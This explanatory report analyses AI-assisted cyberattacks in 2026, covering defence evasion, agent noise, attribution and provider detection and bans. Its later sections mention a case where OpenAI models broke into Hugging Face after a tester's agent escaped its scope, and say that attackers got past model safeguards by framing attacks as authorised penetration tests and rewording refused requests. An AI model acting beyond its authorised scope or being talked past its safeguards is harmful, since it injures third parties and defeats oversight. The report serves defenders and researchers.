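Making files harder to detect and weakening defences both count as defence evasion in version 18. The accounts that did either one therefore can't exceed 84.4% of the total, which means that a sizeable group did both:

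64.7% + 54.9% − 84.4% = 35.2%.

At least 35% of the accounts, or about 290, used Claude both to hide malicious files and to weaken the security measures that might find them. These two aims roughly match Stealth and Defense Impairment, two headings that MITRE introduced in version 19.

The percentages show what people used Claude for, but not whether it worked. If someone got help disguising malware, the account counts towards the 84.4% even if a security program caught the malware at once or the attacker never used it. To measure success, the researchers would also have needed records from the victims. They designed their risk score to show how concerning a case is, and they state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

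Nor does the 84.4% show how much effort attackers put into hiding. An account counts if it used even one evasion technique, and the median account used 16 techniques of all kinds. Suppose each of those 16 had only a one-in-ten chance of being an evasion technique. The chance of finding at least one would still be high:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

Real attackers don't pick techniques at random, but the calculation shows that a modest interest in hiding can produce a very high percentage. The choice of accounts probably raised the figure too, because researchers have more chances to find an evasion request in a more detailed record.

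The study also has no comparison group of attackers who worked without AI. Hackers routinely hid their activity long before language models existed, so a similar study of human attackers might find a similar share. Anthropic had also detected all 832 accounts, whether or not they hid successfully from their victims.

The findings are also limited because only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving between machines in a network. An intruder who does this has to avoid notice in a working network, where security software is running and a security team may be watching. Most of the evasion in the study seems to have been preparation, such as disguising a program before using it.

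Attackers may be shifting from using AI to develop tools toward using it inside compromised networks. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to develop attack tools fell by 12%, while its use to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%. If this shift continues, later data may provide more evidence of how well AI helps attackers hide once they are inside.

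### Why evasion did not mark out the most dangerous attackers

Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk attackers used defence evasion at roughly the same rate. Nearly everyone tried to hide, so trying to hide was a poor indicator of how dangerous an attacker was. Lateral movement was a much better one. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

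AI has probably also made evasion a weaker sign of skill. Well-disguised malware used to suggest a capable author, but a beginner can now ask a model to disguise it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was also a weak sign of skill.

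The risk score gives points for the model's contribution to the harm, so an account that used Claude inside a victim's network was likely to score higher than one that only asked for disguised code. The result for lateral movement is therefore partly a product of the scoring. Evasion doesn't distinguish high-scoring accounts from low-scoring ones, but the researchers would need to know what happened to the victims to say whether it distinguishes attackers who do serious damage from those who do little.

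### A group that automated its disguises

The espionage group GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russia, used AI to hide much more systematically than most. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic argues that each new detection used to slow attackers down, but may now take defenders more effort than the group needs to evade it.

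How much the attackers gain depends on how quickly each side works. Suppose that defenders need 10 days to learn to recognise a new version of a program, and that the attackers then need 10 days to replace it. The attackers have a version that nobody recognises for half of the time:

10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5.

If agents cut the replacement time to half a day, that share rises to about 95%:

10 ÷ (10 + 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

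But if defenders also cut their time to half a day, the share in this invented example falls back to 50%. Automated rebuilding gives attackers a lasting advantage only if defenders don't speed up too, so the qualifier matters in Anthropic's claim that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include the figures needed to do this calculation properly, such as how long each rebuild took. It also omits how often the rebuilt programs escaped notice on victims' machines, which is harder than passing the group's own checks. Anthropic's warning is mainly about static detections, which recognise a malicious program by features defenders have seen before. A rebuilt program may look new, but it still has to steal passwords or copy mailboxes, and defenders may notice that behaviour.

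The group also had malware meant to stop its victims' security software from updating, so that the software would not recognise newer threats.

GTG-20006 stayed hidden long enough to take mail records from at least eight organisations, but it was eventually found. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on how the group reached people through hotel Wi-Fi networks. Anthropic also found the group. The group had used Claude to automate the rebuilding meant to hide it from victims and security companies, so Anthropic could see that work and describe it in detail.

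The Chinese-speaking group that ran agents around the clock took another approach and studied security products themselves. Its agents examined a major intrusion-detection product and found several previously unreported flaws. An attacker might use such a flaw to get past the product or break into the machine running it. According to Anthropic, the group confirmed the flaws in its own laboratory. That is good evidence of research ability, but it falls well short of showing that the group used the flaws to avoid detection in a real attack.

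### Hiding among a victim's own AI traffic

As companies use more AI, attackers' AI traffic may become easier to overlook. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents used more than 50 MITRE techniques and did work that would normally take people about two weeks. According to Fidelis Security's summary of the case, the agents stole the victim's AI access keys and sent their own traffic through the victim's AI services. This made the traffic harder to distinguish from employees' ordinary use of AI.

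The agents left some of their work undisguised. Unit 42's investigators found notes that the agents had passed between sessions, code full of comments explaining what it did, and signs that the agents had been calling several frontier models in parallel. One attempt to plant a hidden way back into the network failed because the company required a second person to approve the change.

During negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that they had used frontier models and specialised agent frameworks. An extortionist has little reason to keep this secret once the victim knows about the attack, and may even hope it sounds frightening. Unit 42 also found technical evidence consistent with the claim.

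### Trading stealth for speed

Investigators often describe agent-run attacks as noisy, meaning they produce a lot of activity that looks out of place. The FBI says ARTEX's "forensically noisy traffic" may set off alerts. According to the FBI, agents sent more than 500 requests to search a website for unlisted pages and catalogued more than 110,000 entries in a company's directory of users and machines. A person might have looked up only the few entries they needed.

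The pace is just as unusual. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that the espionage group VAPOR PANDA ran more than 1,500 commands an hour, whereas someone typing by hand has historically managed about 40 at most. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since VAPOR PANDA was attacking several organisations in parallel, but even the lower one is almost seven times the most a person has typed by hand.

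Otto describes the choice behind this as trading stealth for speed. The trade is hard to avoid because much of an agent's advantage comes from trying many routes quickly and dropping those that fail. Each failed attempt takes the attacker very little effort but may leave a record. An attacker who slowed agents to a human pace of 40 commands an hour would lose much of that advantage, because the 1,500 commands that VAPOR PANDA's agents ran in one hour would take more than 37 hours.

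In a test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ARTEX's agents seemed to show little caution. The company's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of the framework in an Amazon cloud environment planted with decoys that ordinary users would have no reason to touch. The agents touched at least one decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. That result would be unlikely if the agents touched decoys in fewer than about 95% of runs under the same conditions.

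Tracebit designed the environment and benefits from the result, so the rate could be lower in a real company's network. The test also measured whether the agents gave themselves away, not whether a security team would have stopped them. Still, the result fits the other evidence. On Irregular's short hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra was no better at evasion than the model before it, although it had improved at almost everything else.

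### Why agents write so much down

A human intruder can remember the plan of an attack, but a language model keeps no memory between sessions. The agent framework therefore has to store the goal, the findings and the stolen passwords as text and give them back to the model when it needs them. Agents that work in parallel also need a shared record, or they would repeat each other's work. ARTEX's agents, for example, share a store of facts, findings and goals, as Trent describes.

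The operator needs these records too. Someone directing attacks on dozens of organisations can't watch every command, and may have to read the agents' notes to decide what to do next. The features that let one person run a large operation therefore also create a detailed written record of it.

Some of this writing ends up on victims' machines. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes JadePuffer, an operation that the security company Sysdig documented in mid-2026. Many people called it the first ransomware attack run entirely by agents. Its code contained long comments in ordinary language, including an explanation of why the agent prioritized certain databases. People who write malware rarely include such explanations. Sysdig's researchers thought the comments came from language models' habit of explaining the code they write.

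Frameworks can leave traces of their own. Huntress found internal identifiers that had leaked from ARTEX during intrusions, apparently labels the framework used to track its agents' intentions. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also found that agents left "distinct operational traces" in campaigns where they used standard tools. Many attackers could have used the same tools, but the traces showed investigators that agents were probably using them.

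Heavily commented code suggests that a model wrote it, but a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and run it by hand. Leaked identifiers are better evidence that a framework was running, although they depend on how its developers built it. Other people have already modified ARTEX, and a later version may not leave the same traces.

### What the recovered transcripts show

The most detailed records have come from attackers' own servers. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that investigators identified ARTEX in the South Korean bank thefts because CrowdStrike recovered configuration files and session histories from the operators' infrastructure. Vehent doesn't suggest that the banks' own records would have been enough to identify ARTEX.

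VAPOR PANDA made a similar mistake. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server controlling the group's agents intermittently exposed its tools, target files and transcripts. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts.

The transcripts contain a written statement of what the attacker wanted, which investigators usually have to infer from the attacker's commands. Labels marked the human operator's messages, and each message had a timestamp, so CrowdStrike could see which decisions a person had made and which the agents had made themselves.

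The instructions also show that the human operator was thinking about concealment. During an attack on a global pharmaceutical company, the operator asked the agents to find machines without CrowdStrike's security software. By concentrating on those machines, the agents could avoid having to defeat the software. Trent writes that CrowdStrike saw similar checks built into the agents' routine, so the preference did not come only from the operator.

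A security company has the clearest view of machines that run its software, and these attackers were looking for machines that didn't. CrowdStrike may therefore have the least evidence about the machines that mattered most to the attackers.

Operators were responsible for securing their servers, so an exposed server doesn't show that agents are bad at hiding. But leaving a server exposed can do an operator more harm when agents do the work. A human team's server might contain stolen files and a few tools, while an agent framework's server may also contain the plan, the reasoning behind it and the operator's orders.

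### When being noticed doesn't matter

An alert helps defenders only if somebody acts on it in time. The FBI says that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little time to organise a response before the agents reach their objective. For example, if a three-hour attack begins at 2 a.m. and sets off an alert ten minutes later, but nobody reads the alert until 8 a.m., the attack will have been over for three hours.

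John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that he expects criminals to favour this approach and move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". He gave the example of a group that carried out a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. The group had taken over an organisation's cloud systems and run its agent framework from there.

VAPOR PANDA's results support the idea that a noisy campaign can succeed, although estimates of how well it did vary widely. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of its 200 or more targets. According to Trent, comments to the press put the share with confirmed or "moderate-confidence" evidence of intrusion at roughly 70%. For 200 targets, that comes to about 140:

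200 × 0.7 = 140.

Kapko (2026), *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, also gives this number in its headline and describes all 140 as compromised. That claim is stronger than moderate-confidence evidence supports. The true number is probably between 9 and 140, and the earlier success rate of 4.5% is best read as a minimum. Even the strictest count includes serious breaches, such as the extensive intrusions that Bot Mutiny reports at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

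Activity that defenders can easily notice is usually a bigger problem for a spy than for a thief, because a spy needs to stay hidden for longer. This helps explain why GTG-20006 worked so hard to keep its malware undetected, while VAPOR PANDA, which had many targets, could tolerate losing some of them.

Speed helps attackers much less against defences that work automatically. Endpoint protection blocked some ARTEX agents despite their speed, because the software did not have to wait for a person to read an alert. Attackers can most safely set off alerts where defenders depend on people to respond to them.

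### Requests that look legitimate

Vehent argues that agent-run attacks can also be hard to detect because no single request looks abnormal. In the South Korean thefts, the attackers sent properly formed requests to services built to answer such requests, including one that let people check the progress of a loan application. The traffic came from dozens of addresses in several countries, and there was no malicious program for a scanner to find.

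The attack became visible only when several weak signs appeared together. For example, one session might look up an unusual number of records while similar requests arrived from several other places. Each sign also occurs in innocent traffic. Suppose that there are four such signs, that each appears in 5% of ordinary sessions, and that a bank handles a million sessions a day. An alarm for any one sign would go off 50,000 times a day, and nobody could investigate them all. If the signs were independent, all four would coincide by chance only about six times:

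1,000,000 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 6.

In real traffic the signs would tend to occur together, so there would be more false alarms than this. But the example shows why a bank could record every step of a theft and still not notice it.

This is compatible with the FBI's description of ARTEX as noisy, because an attack can be noisy overall even if each part looks ordinary. How easily an attack is noticed also depends on where the agents are working. Rapid scanning or a burst of failed sign-ins stands out in almost any network, but requests to a public service are much easier to miss because thousands of customers are making similar ones. The ConnectWise attackers had a similar advantage because their agents signed in to customers' systems as an application the customers already trusted.

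This cover came mainly from flaws in the victims' own software rather than from AI. The Korean services had flaws that let someone retrieve other people's records by changing an identifier in the request, and Vehent notes that security specialists have been reporting flaws of this kind for 20 years. A simple script could exploit one without looking any more suspicious than an agent would. The agents helped by finding such flaws across many systems and exploiting them quickly, which lets more attackers benefit from this cover.

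Vehent also says that the cost of attacking one more target is falling fast, while the cost of investigating an alert has not changed. If so, attackers may sometimes benefit from setting off many alerts, because a security team that receives ten times as many has to ignore more of them, including some that matter. There is no public evidence that the operators in these cases planned this, but they could benefit from it anyway.

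### Little sign of agents destroying evidence

Nearly all of these cases involve avoiding notice. Public reports contain very little about AI agents deleting or falsifying evidence that already exists.

The closest example is only loosely connected with agents. The South Korean security company Genians found malware variants that delete command histories, the records of commands typed on a machine. Genians thought the attackers were trying to interfere with both automated and manual analysis of the malware. But the deletion was a fixed routine that runs the same way whoever starts it, so it does not show that an agent recognised evidence and decided to remove it.

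Some other cases look similar but had different purposes. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report tampered with a victim's backups, which could have made it harder to establish what the original system looked like. Anthropic thinks the aim was to get back in after the victim restored them. One of the scripts found with exploit_agent erased rival attackers' hidden backdoors. This would have destroyed evidence of the rivals' intrusions, probably as a side effect of keeping them out.

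The study of 832 accounts does not settle the matter either. More than half of the accounts used Claude to weaken defences, which can stop a machine from keeping new records but usually leaves existing ones intact. The MITRE catalogue lists removing existing traces as a separate technique, which is not among the four most common that Guru and colleagues name. Some users may still have asked Claude for help with it.

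Agents might rarely destroy evidence, for good reasons. A gap in the records could alert someone, and copies could survive elsewhere. A criminal who plans to contact the victim the next day also gains little from deleting the record of a theft.

However, if an agent destroyed all traces of an intrusion, the attack might never be publicly reported, like other well-hidden attacks. If the agent removed only some of them, investigators might notice that evidence was missing but be unable to tell whether a person, a script or an agent had removed it.

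## Can investigators still tell who was behind an attack?

Investigators can still identify some attackers who use AI, but how much they learn varies widely. Anthropic traced GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group whose agents searched for software flaws around the clock, to the city of Changsha and identified two of the operators as university students. Google learned little about the people behind exploit_agent except that one of them wrote Russian. AI has made skill, tools and writing style less useful as clues, but investigators can still learn a lot from an attacker's choice of victims, servers, accounts and payments, and most of all from the attacker's mistakes.

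### How attribution works

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), Rid and Buchanan, then researchers at King's College London, describe attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty at three levels. They reject the idea that investigators either solve a case or fail to.

Investigators often start with technical evidence, such as malicious code, network addresses and system logs, which helps explain how the intruder got in. At the operational level, they combine this with information from outside the network to work out what kind of attacker they face and whether several break-ins belong to one campaign. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Their conclusions tend to become less certain at each stage, since a log can show which program an intruder ran but rarely who wanted the stolen files.

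In one case from 2014, a CrowdStrike researcher noticed the same nickname in several coordinated break-ins. Registration records linked it to a named man, whose online photo album included pictures from an office. The researcher matched the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find the evidence convincing because it combines several sources, but note that the security firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical about research into individuals.

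Governments can draw on more kinds of evidence than companies can. After foreign spies broke into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies in the late 1990s, American investigators combined computer records with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspects' buildings. They attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A company may therefore fail to identify an attacker because it lacks sources that an intelligence agency has.

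Rid and Buchanan want investigators to say how likely they think a conclusion is, because certainty is rare. Careful reports on AI-directed attacks do this. For example, Anthropic writes that the GTG-10007 operators were "likely" living in Changsha, and CrowdStrike writes that a suspect in the South Korean bank thefts "may be" a particular person. Headlines that repeat these claims can easily leave those qualifiers out.

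### Skill no longer narrows the field

Investigators have often used an attack's difficulty to shorten the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan's best example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Its makers needed centrifuges of the same type for testing and detailed knowledge of the site's equipment, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. A language model can't provide that kind of hardware, so this reasoning still works when an attack requires rare equipment or closely guarded information.

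Judging attackers by their sophistication works much less well for an ordinary intrusion. Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. For example, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, and got into at least four sites. Investigators might once have taken the use of a new flaw as a sign of a well-resourced team. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar concern from Google.

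An example with invented figures shows how much the change could matter. Suppose that states are behind 20 of every 100 attacks. Investigators see sophisticated methods in 80% of the state attacks and 10% of the others, which makes 16 sophisticated attacks by states and 8 by everyone else. If all they know about an attack is that it was sophisticated, the probability that a state was responsible is:

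16 ÷ (16 + 8) ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Statisticians call the original 20% the prior and the updated 67% the posterior. Now suppose that AI raises the share of sophisticated attacks among non-state attackers from 10% to 60%, so that they carry out 48 of them:

16 ÷ (16 + 48) = 0.25, or 25%.

In this example, states behave exactly as before, but sophistication is now a weaker clue that a state was behind an attack because other attackers show it too. Sophistication used to be eight times as common in state attacks as in others, and is now 1.3 times as common.

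Another clue can make up for the loss. Suppose that all the victims are ministries and arms makers involved in the same war, and that this pattern appears in 30% of state attacks and 3% of others, whether or not the methods are sophisticated. Of the 64 sophisticated attacks, about 4.8 by states and 1.4 by others would fit the pattern, and the probability of a state attacker would rise to 77%:

4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 1.44) ≈ 0.77.

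Real investigators don't have percentages like these. They would struggle to justify even the prior, which AI may also have changed by bringing in more non-state attackers. Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical treatments of cyberattacks can hide a lack of insight behind false precision. The example is therefore useful for showing whether a clue has become stronger or weaker evidence, but not for deciding a case.

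### Shared tools and lost habits

An attacker's tools can be good evidence of who they are if few people have those tools. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written Stuxnet and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key parts and the code was not widely available. Widely used tools are much weaker evidence. ARTEX is now one of them, since the South Korean bank thief, Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA all used it within a few weeks of each other.

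ARTEX comes from China, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), but that is evidence about its developer, not about everyone who downloads it. The use of AI is an even weaker clue. Google's John Hultquist says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that it is now safe to assume every attacker uses AI.

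Attackers' writing habits can also help identify them. In 2014, Kaspersky suspected that native Spanish speakers had made a spying program called Careto, partly because its files contained Spanish slang. Language mistakes in fake emails can be a clue too. Attackers can remove much of this evidence by using a model to write fluent emails in many languages and code in the model's own style. Two unrelated attackers who use the same model may produce similar work, and investigators could mistake them for one group.

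Operators still have to tell the model what to do, and they have little reason to use a foreign language. The Russian comments in exploit_agent included instructions for the person using it. As AI writes more of the malware and fake emails, the best language evidence may increasingly be in prompts, notes and configuration files. Investigators usually see these only if they get access to the attacker's systems or accounts.

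Agents can also obscure an attacker's working hours. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems were active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. GTG-10007's agents kept collecting documents and looking for flaws while their operators were away. To work out an operator's hours, investigators would need to separate the operator's own messages from the agents' activity, as CrowdStrike could with VAPOR PANDA's recovered transcripts.

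The amount of noise an attacker makes has also become harder to interpret. Rid and Buchanan treat the balance between speed and stealth as a clue to an attacker's intentions and fear of reprisal. But when an attacker uses a ready-made framework, its developer may have chosen that balance instead.

### What still gives attackers away

An attacker's choice of targets is still a good clue to motive. GTG-20006, the group that Anthropic links to Russia, scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. It also stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Together, these actions fit a country at war with Ukraine much better than a criminal, although a criminal might have sold the stolen material.

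Attackers who choose targets indiscriminately reveal less about their motives. Cisco Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses on a server belonging to another Chinese-speaking attacker who used agents. Investigators can infer very little about motive from a list that long, although they may learn more from what the attacker did after getting in.

Attackers also need servers and web addresses, which they often reuse to save money and effort. If they rent them, the provider may have registration records. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the web addresses behind a scanning system and a traffic relay, according to *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026). A contractor group had built both while working for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. The group had operated since 2018, so investigators may need years to gather such evidence.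 AI could make this harder by making servers and addresses easier to replace. GTG-20006 has already used it to register web addresses and set up the servers for its fake emails.

In the published cases that Rid and Buchanan examined, the evidence that was generally most convincing came from mistakes. For example, the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, promoted the site under a username he had also used in a post that gave an email address containing his real name.

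People who direct AI agents also make mistakes that leave evidence for investigators. CloudSEK, a security company, reconstructed a campaign aimed largely at cryptocurrency organisations entirely from files in the operator's working directory, including agent transcripts and a history of typed commands. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io, 2026) describes three unprotected folders that researchers found on a server in Hong Kong in July 2026. The files showed an agent exploring the ministry's network. Such files can show in detail what someone told an agent to do without revealing that person's name.

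Collecting money can also help investigators identify criminals. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have received bug bounties (rewards for reporting software flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. If so, whoever paid the rewards must have known where to send them. Bitcoin ransoms leave a trail because the payments are public, but investigators still have to connect the receiving address to a person. Payment trails are less useful against state spies, who don't need to make money from their victims, although payments for their servers may still provide evidence.

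Account records can link an attack to sign-up details, payments and whatever else the person used the account for. But some attackers use stolen AI accounts, so these records can also mislead investigators. Kang Lee argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the companies behind the models don't report criminal misuse.

Lee describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 in which up to eight AI agents mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had broken in but did not say where the attack came from. The Israeli security firm Dream investigated but could not determine which model the agents used. Unless investigators can identify the model, they don't know which company to ask for records. The case doesn't show that Chinese models are harder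 to trace, because nobody knows whether the model was Chinese.

### Four attributions compared

In four of the best-known cases, investigators learned very different things.

| Case | What investigators reported | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them students | Whether they were working for anyone |
| GTG-20006 | Activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group | The operators' real names |
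| exploit_agent | Russian comments in the code | The people, group and country |
| South Korean banks | A possible suspect, aged 26, in China's Guangdong province | Whether this was the right person, and whether others took part |

Anthropic learned the most about individuals in the GTG-10007 case. The two students were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering in Hunan, the province that includes Changsha. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. A victim's logs would rarely contain details like these.

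The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, and gained access to a retailer's live systems. One of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anyone judging the group by this output alone might have assumed it was a large professional team.

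It is less clear who the students and their colleagues were working for. Thirteen of their agents collected material such as US military contract notices, and Anthropic thought the collection matched a state's intelligence priorities. But the operators' hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is harder to explain if a Chinese intelligence service was directing them. They may have been contractors with a sideline, or students who hoped to sell what they found. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a sponsor.

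Investigators know more about the organisation behind GTG-20006 than about the people involved. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments have connected with Russia's foreign intelligence service. That is weaker than an independent identification, but the group's targets, methods and language all fit the link. Anthropic identifies only one person, a Russian-speaking operator, and only by an online nickname.

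The evidence about exploit_agent is much thinner. Otto reports that Google based its attribution on the Russian comments in the code. They indicate that someone who wrote Russian worked on it, but people speak Russian in many countries, and Rid and Buchanan point out that language clues are fairly easy to fake. The code's author and its operator could also be different people, and the choice of French victims doesn't identify either.

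CrowdStrike had found a possible suspect in the South Korean case, though it called the attacker "unknown" in the title of its October report. According to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), the company discovered personal details while analysing the attacker's infrastructure and AI coding sessions. Such details might belong to the attacker, a colleague, or someone whose data the attacker had stolen. Lee Hyo-jin reported on 8 October that CrowdStrike thought the motive was financial and that police were still examining whether an individual or an organised group was responsible.

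Companies, not governments, published all four findings. The two fullest attributions came from Anthropic, whose model the attackers had used. Google and CrowdStrike relied on what the attackers had left on servers and in coding sessions. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that access to the attacker's side of the operation matters more for attribution than the quality of the victim's logs.

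### From a suspect to a conviction

A threat-intelligence report can be useful even if it only identifies who was probably responsible, but a criminal court in Britain or the United States needs proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed a particular offence. The 67% in the earlier example would give an investigator a good lead, but it should not be enough to convict anyone.

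Prosecutors have to link the attack to a machine or account and then show who was using it at the time. Several people may share a nickname, and a stolen account leads investigators first to its innocent owner. If a private company copied the evidence from an attacker's server, the defence may ask how the company got it and whether anyone could have changed it.

Even a strong case may never reach a courtroom, because neither China nor Russia extradites its own citizens. The 2014 American indictment of the five Chinese officers described the victims and the timing of the thefts in detail, but Rid and Buchanan note that it revealed little of the evidence identifying the officers. Without a trial, no defence lawyer can test that evidence.

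Publicity can still disrupt an operation. The people behind the Careto operation shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. After the security firm Mandiant exposed a Chinese army hacking group in 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost four months more. But Rid and Buchanan foresaw that attackers might stop fearing exposure if it had no other consequences.

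### Who is responsible for what an agent does

Neither British nor American computer-crime law requires the offender to type each command. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to programs or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The person does not need to have a particular computer or particular data in mind. An operator who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find could therefore commit the offence without knowing which server the agent will attack.

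In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or who intentionally cause damage by knowingly sending a program or command. A more general federal law treats people as principal offenders when they wilfully cause an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. These laws are older than AI agents, but they fairly easily cover an attacker who chooses a target and orders an agent to steal from it.

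In 1988, a graduate student called Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the United States. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. Congress has since rewritten the law to distinguish between damage caused intentionally, recklessly or otherwise, so an operator's liability for damage an AI agent unexpectedly causes would depend on the charge.

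Agents may make intent easier to prove, because operators have to write down their instructions. But those instructions may be misleading. The attackers in the Taiwan case got past the model's safeguards by calling their attack an authorised penetration test, and a defendant might claim to have believed that the test was authorised. A genuine tester would normally have a contract or the network owner's permission to support that claim.

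The law is much less clear when nobody intended an intrusion. A tester with permission to attack one network might lose control of an agent, which then enters another. Something similar happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, argues that an organisation remains responsible if it builds an autonomous system, loosens its restrictions and fails to contain it. His argument about accountability is persuasive, but most hacking offences require intention or knowledge, which prosecutors might not be able to prove after an accident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case, so it won't decide whether anyone committed a crime.

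## What can AI companies see and stop?

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can often see more of an attack than any victim can, which helps explain how Anthropic traced GTG-10007 to two students in Hunan. The company can also cut the attacker off. But it can do these things only while the attacker uses its model, and stolen accounts can disguise the attacker's identity. Much of the ARTEX activity in autumn 2026 ran on models that anyone can download. Provider controls now do little to protect badly defended organisations, but they seem to have kept most attackers away from the most capable models. Some security specialists concluded that banning accounts no longer works, which goes further than the evidence supports.

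### What a provider sees and a victim doesn't

With each request, the agent framework has to send the model its goal, the latest results and a list of available tools, and the model returns the next step. All of this passes through the AI provider's computers, even if the commands run somewhere else. A victim's records cover only its own network and might show a strange command, but the provider might have the order that led to it and the stolen data that came back.

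A provider can also see many of an attacker's targets at once. Anthropic tracked 42 targets of GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organisations, and reports that the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. A political party that found an unfamiliar administrator account on its website would have had no obvious way to connect it with a break-in at a newspaper.

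Account details can also link AI use to an attack. OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users seemed to be serving Chinese intelligence priorities. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The recipients would have seen the address but not known that it was tied to a ChatGPT account.

Providers also see only part of what attackers do. A provider may see someone write malware but never learn whether the malware worked. Attackers also use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so each company may see only a fragment of the operation. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. Others buy a model through another company's cloud service, which may not support the same checks. In October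 2026, for example, Amazon's Bedrock service did not yet let Anthropic staff review automatic safety warnings about customers using Claude.

### From a warning sign to a ban

Providers handle too many requests for people to read, so detection starts with software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a system that monitors for signs of suspicious activity and can suspend access once those signs pass a threshold. If a business has given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. Otherwise, one person's behaviour can lead OpenAI to suspend the whole organisation's access. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

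Providers also block individual requests. They train the model to refuse some, and run separate filters that can stop requests the model would have answered. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Blocking requests one at a time is not enough against a persistent attacker. Take GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's tests, and suppose an attacker words the same request in 20 ways, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is:

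1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one version will probably refuse similar ones. But the example shows why providers monitor accounts as well as individual requests. An attacker who eventually succeeds may have been refused many times first, and those refusals are good evidence of what they were trying to do.

After an automatic warning, investigators have to work out whether several accounts belong to one operation and who its victims are. This can be slow. Anthropic took ten days to do it for the 2025 spying campaign.

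Companies usually ban the accounts next. Anthropic banned those it linked to GTG-10007 and added monitoring to catch related activity. Google does the same with Gemini accounts and sometimes goes further. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTSPY, phone malware that sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen to get instructions on what to press next. Google disabled the assets associated with it. A ban can stop such malware from getting instructions, but the malware stays on the phone.

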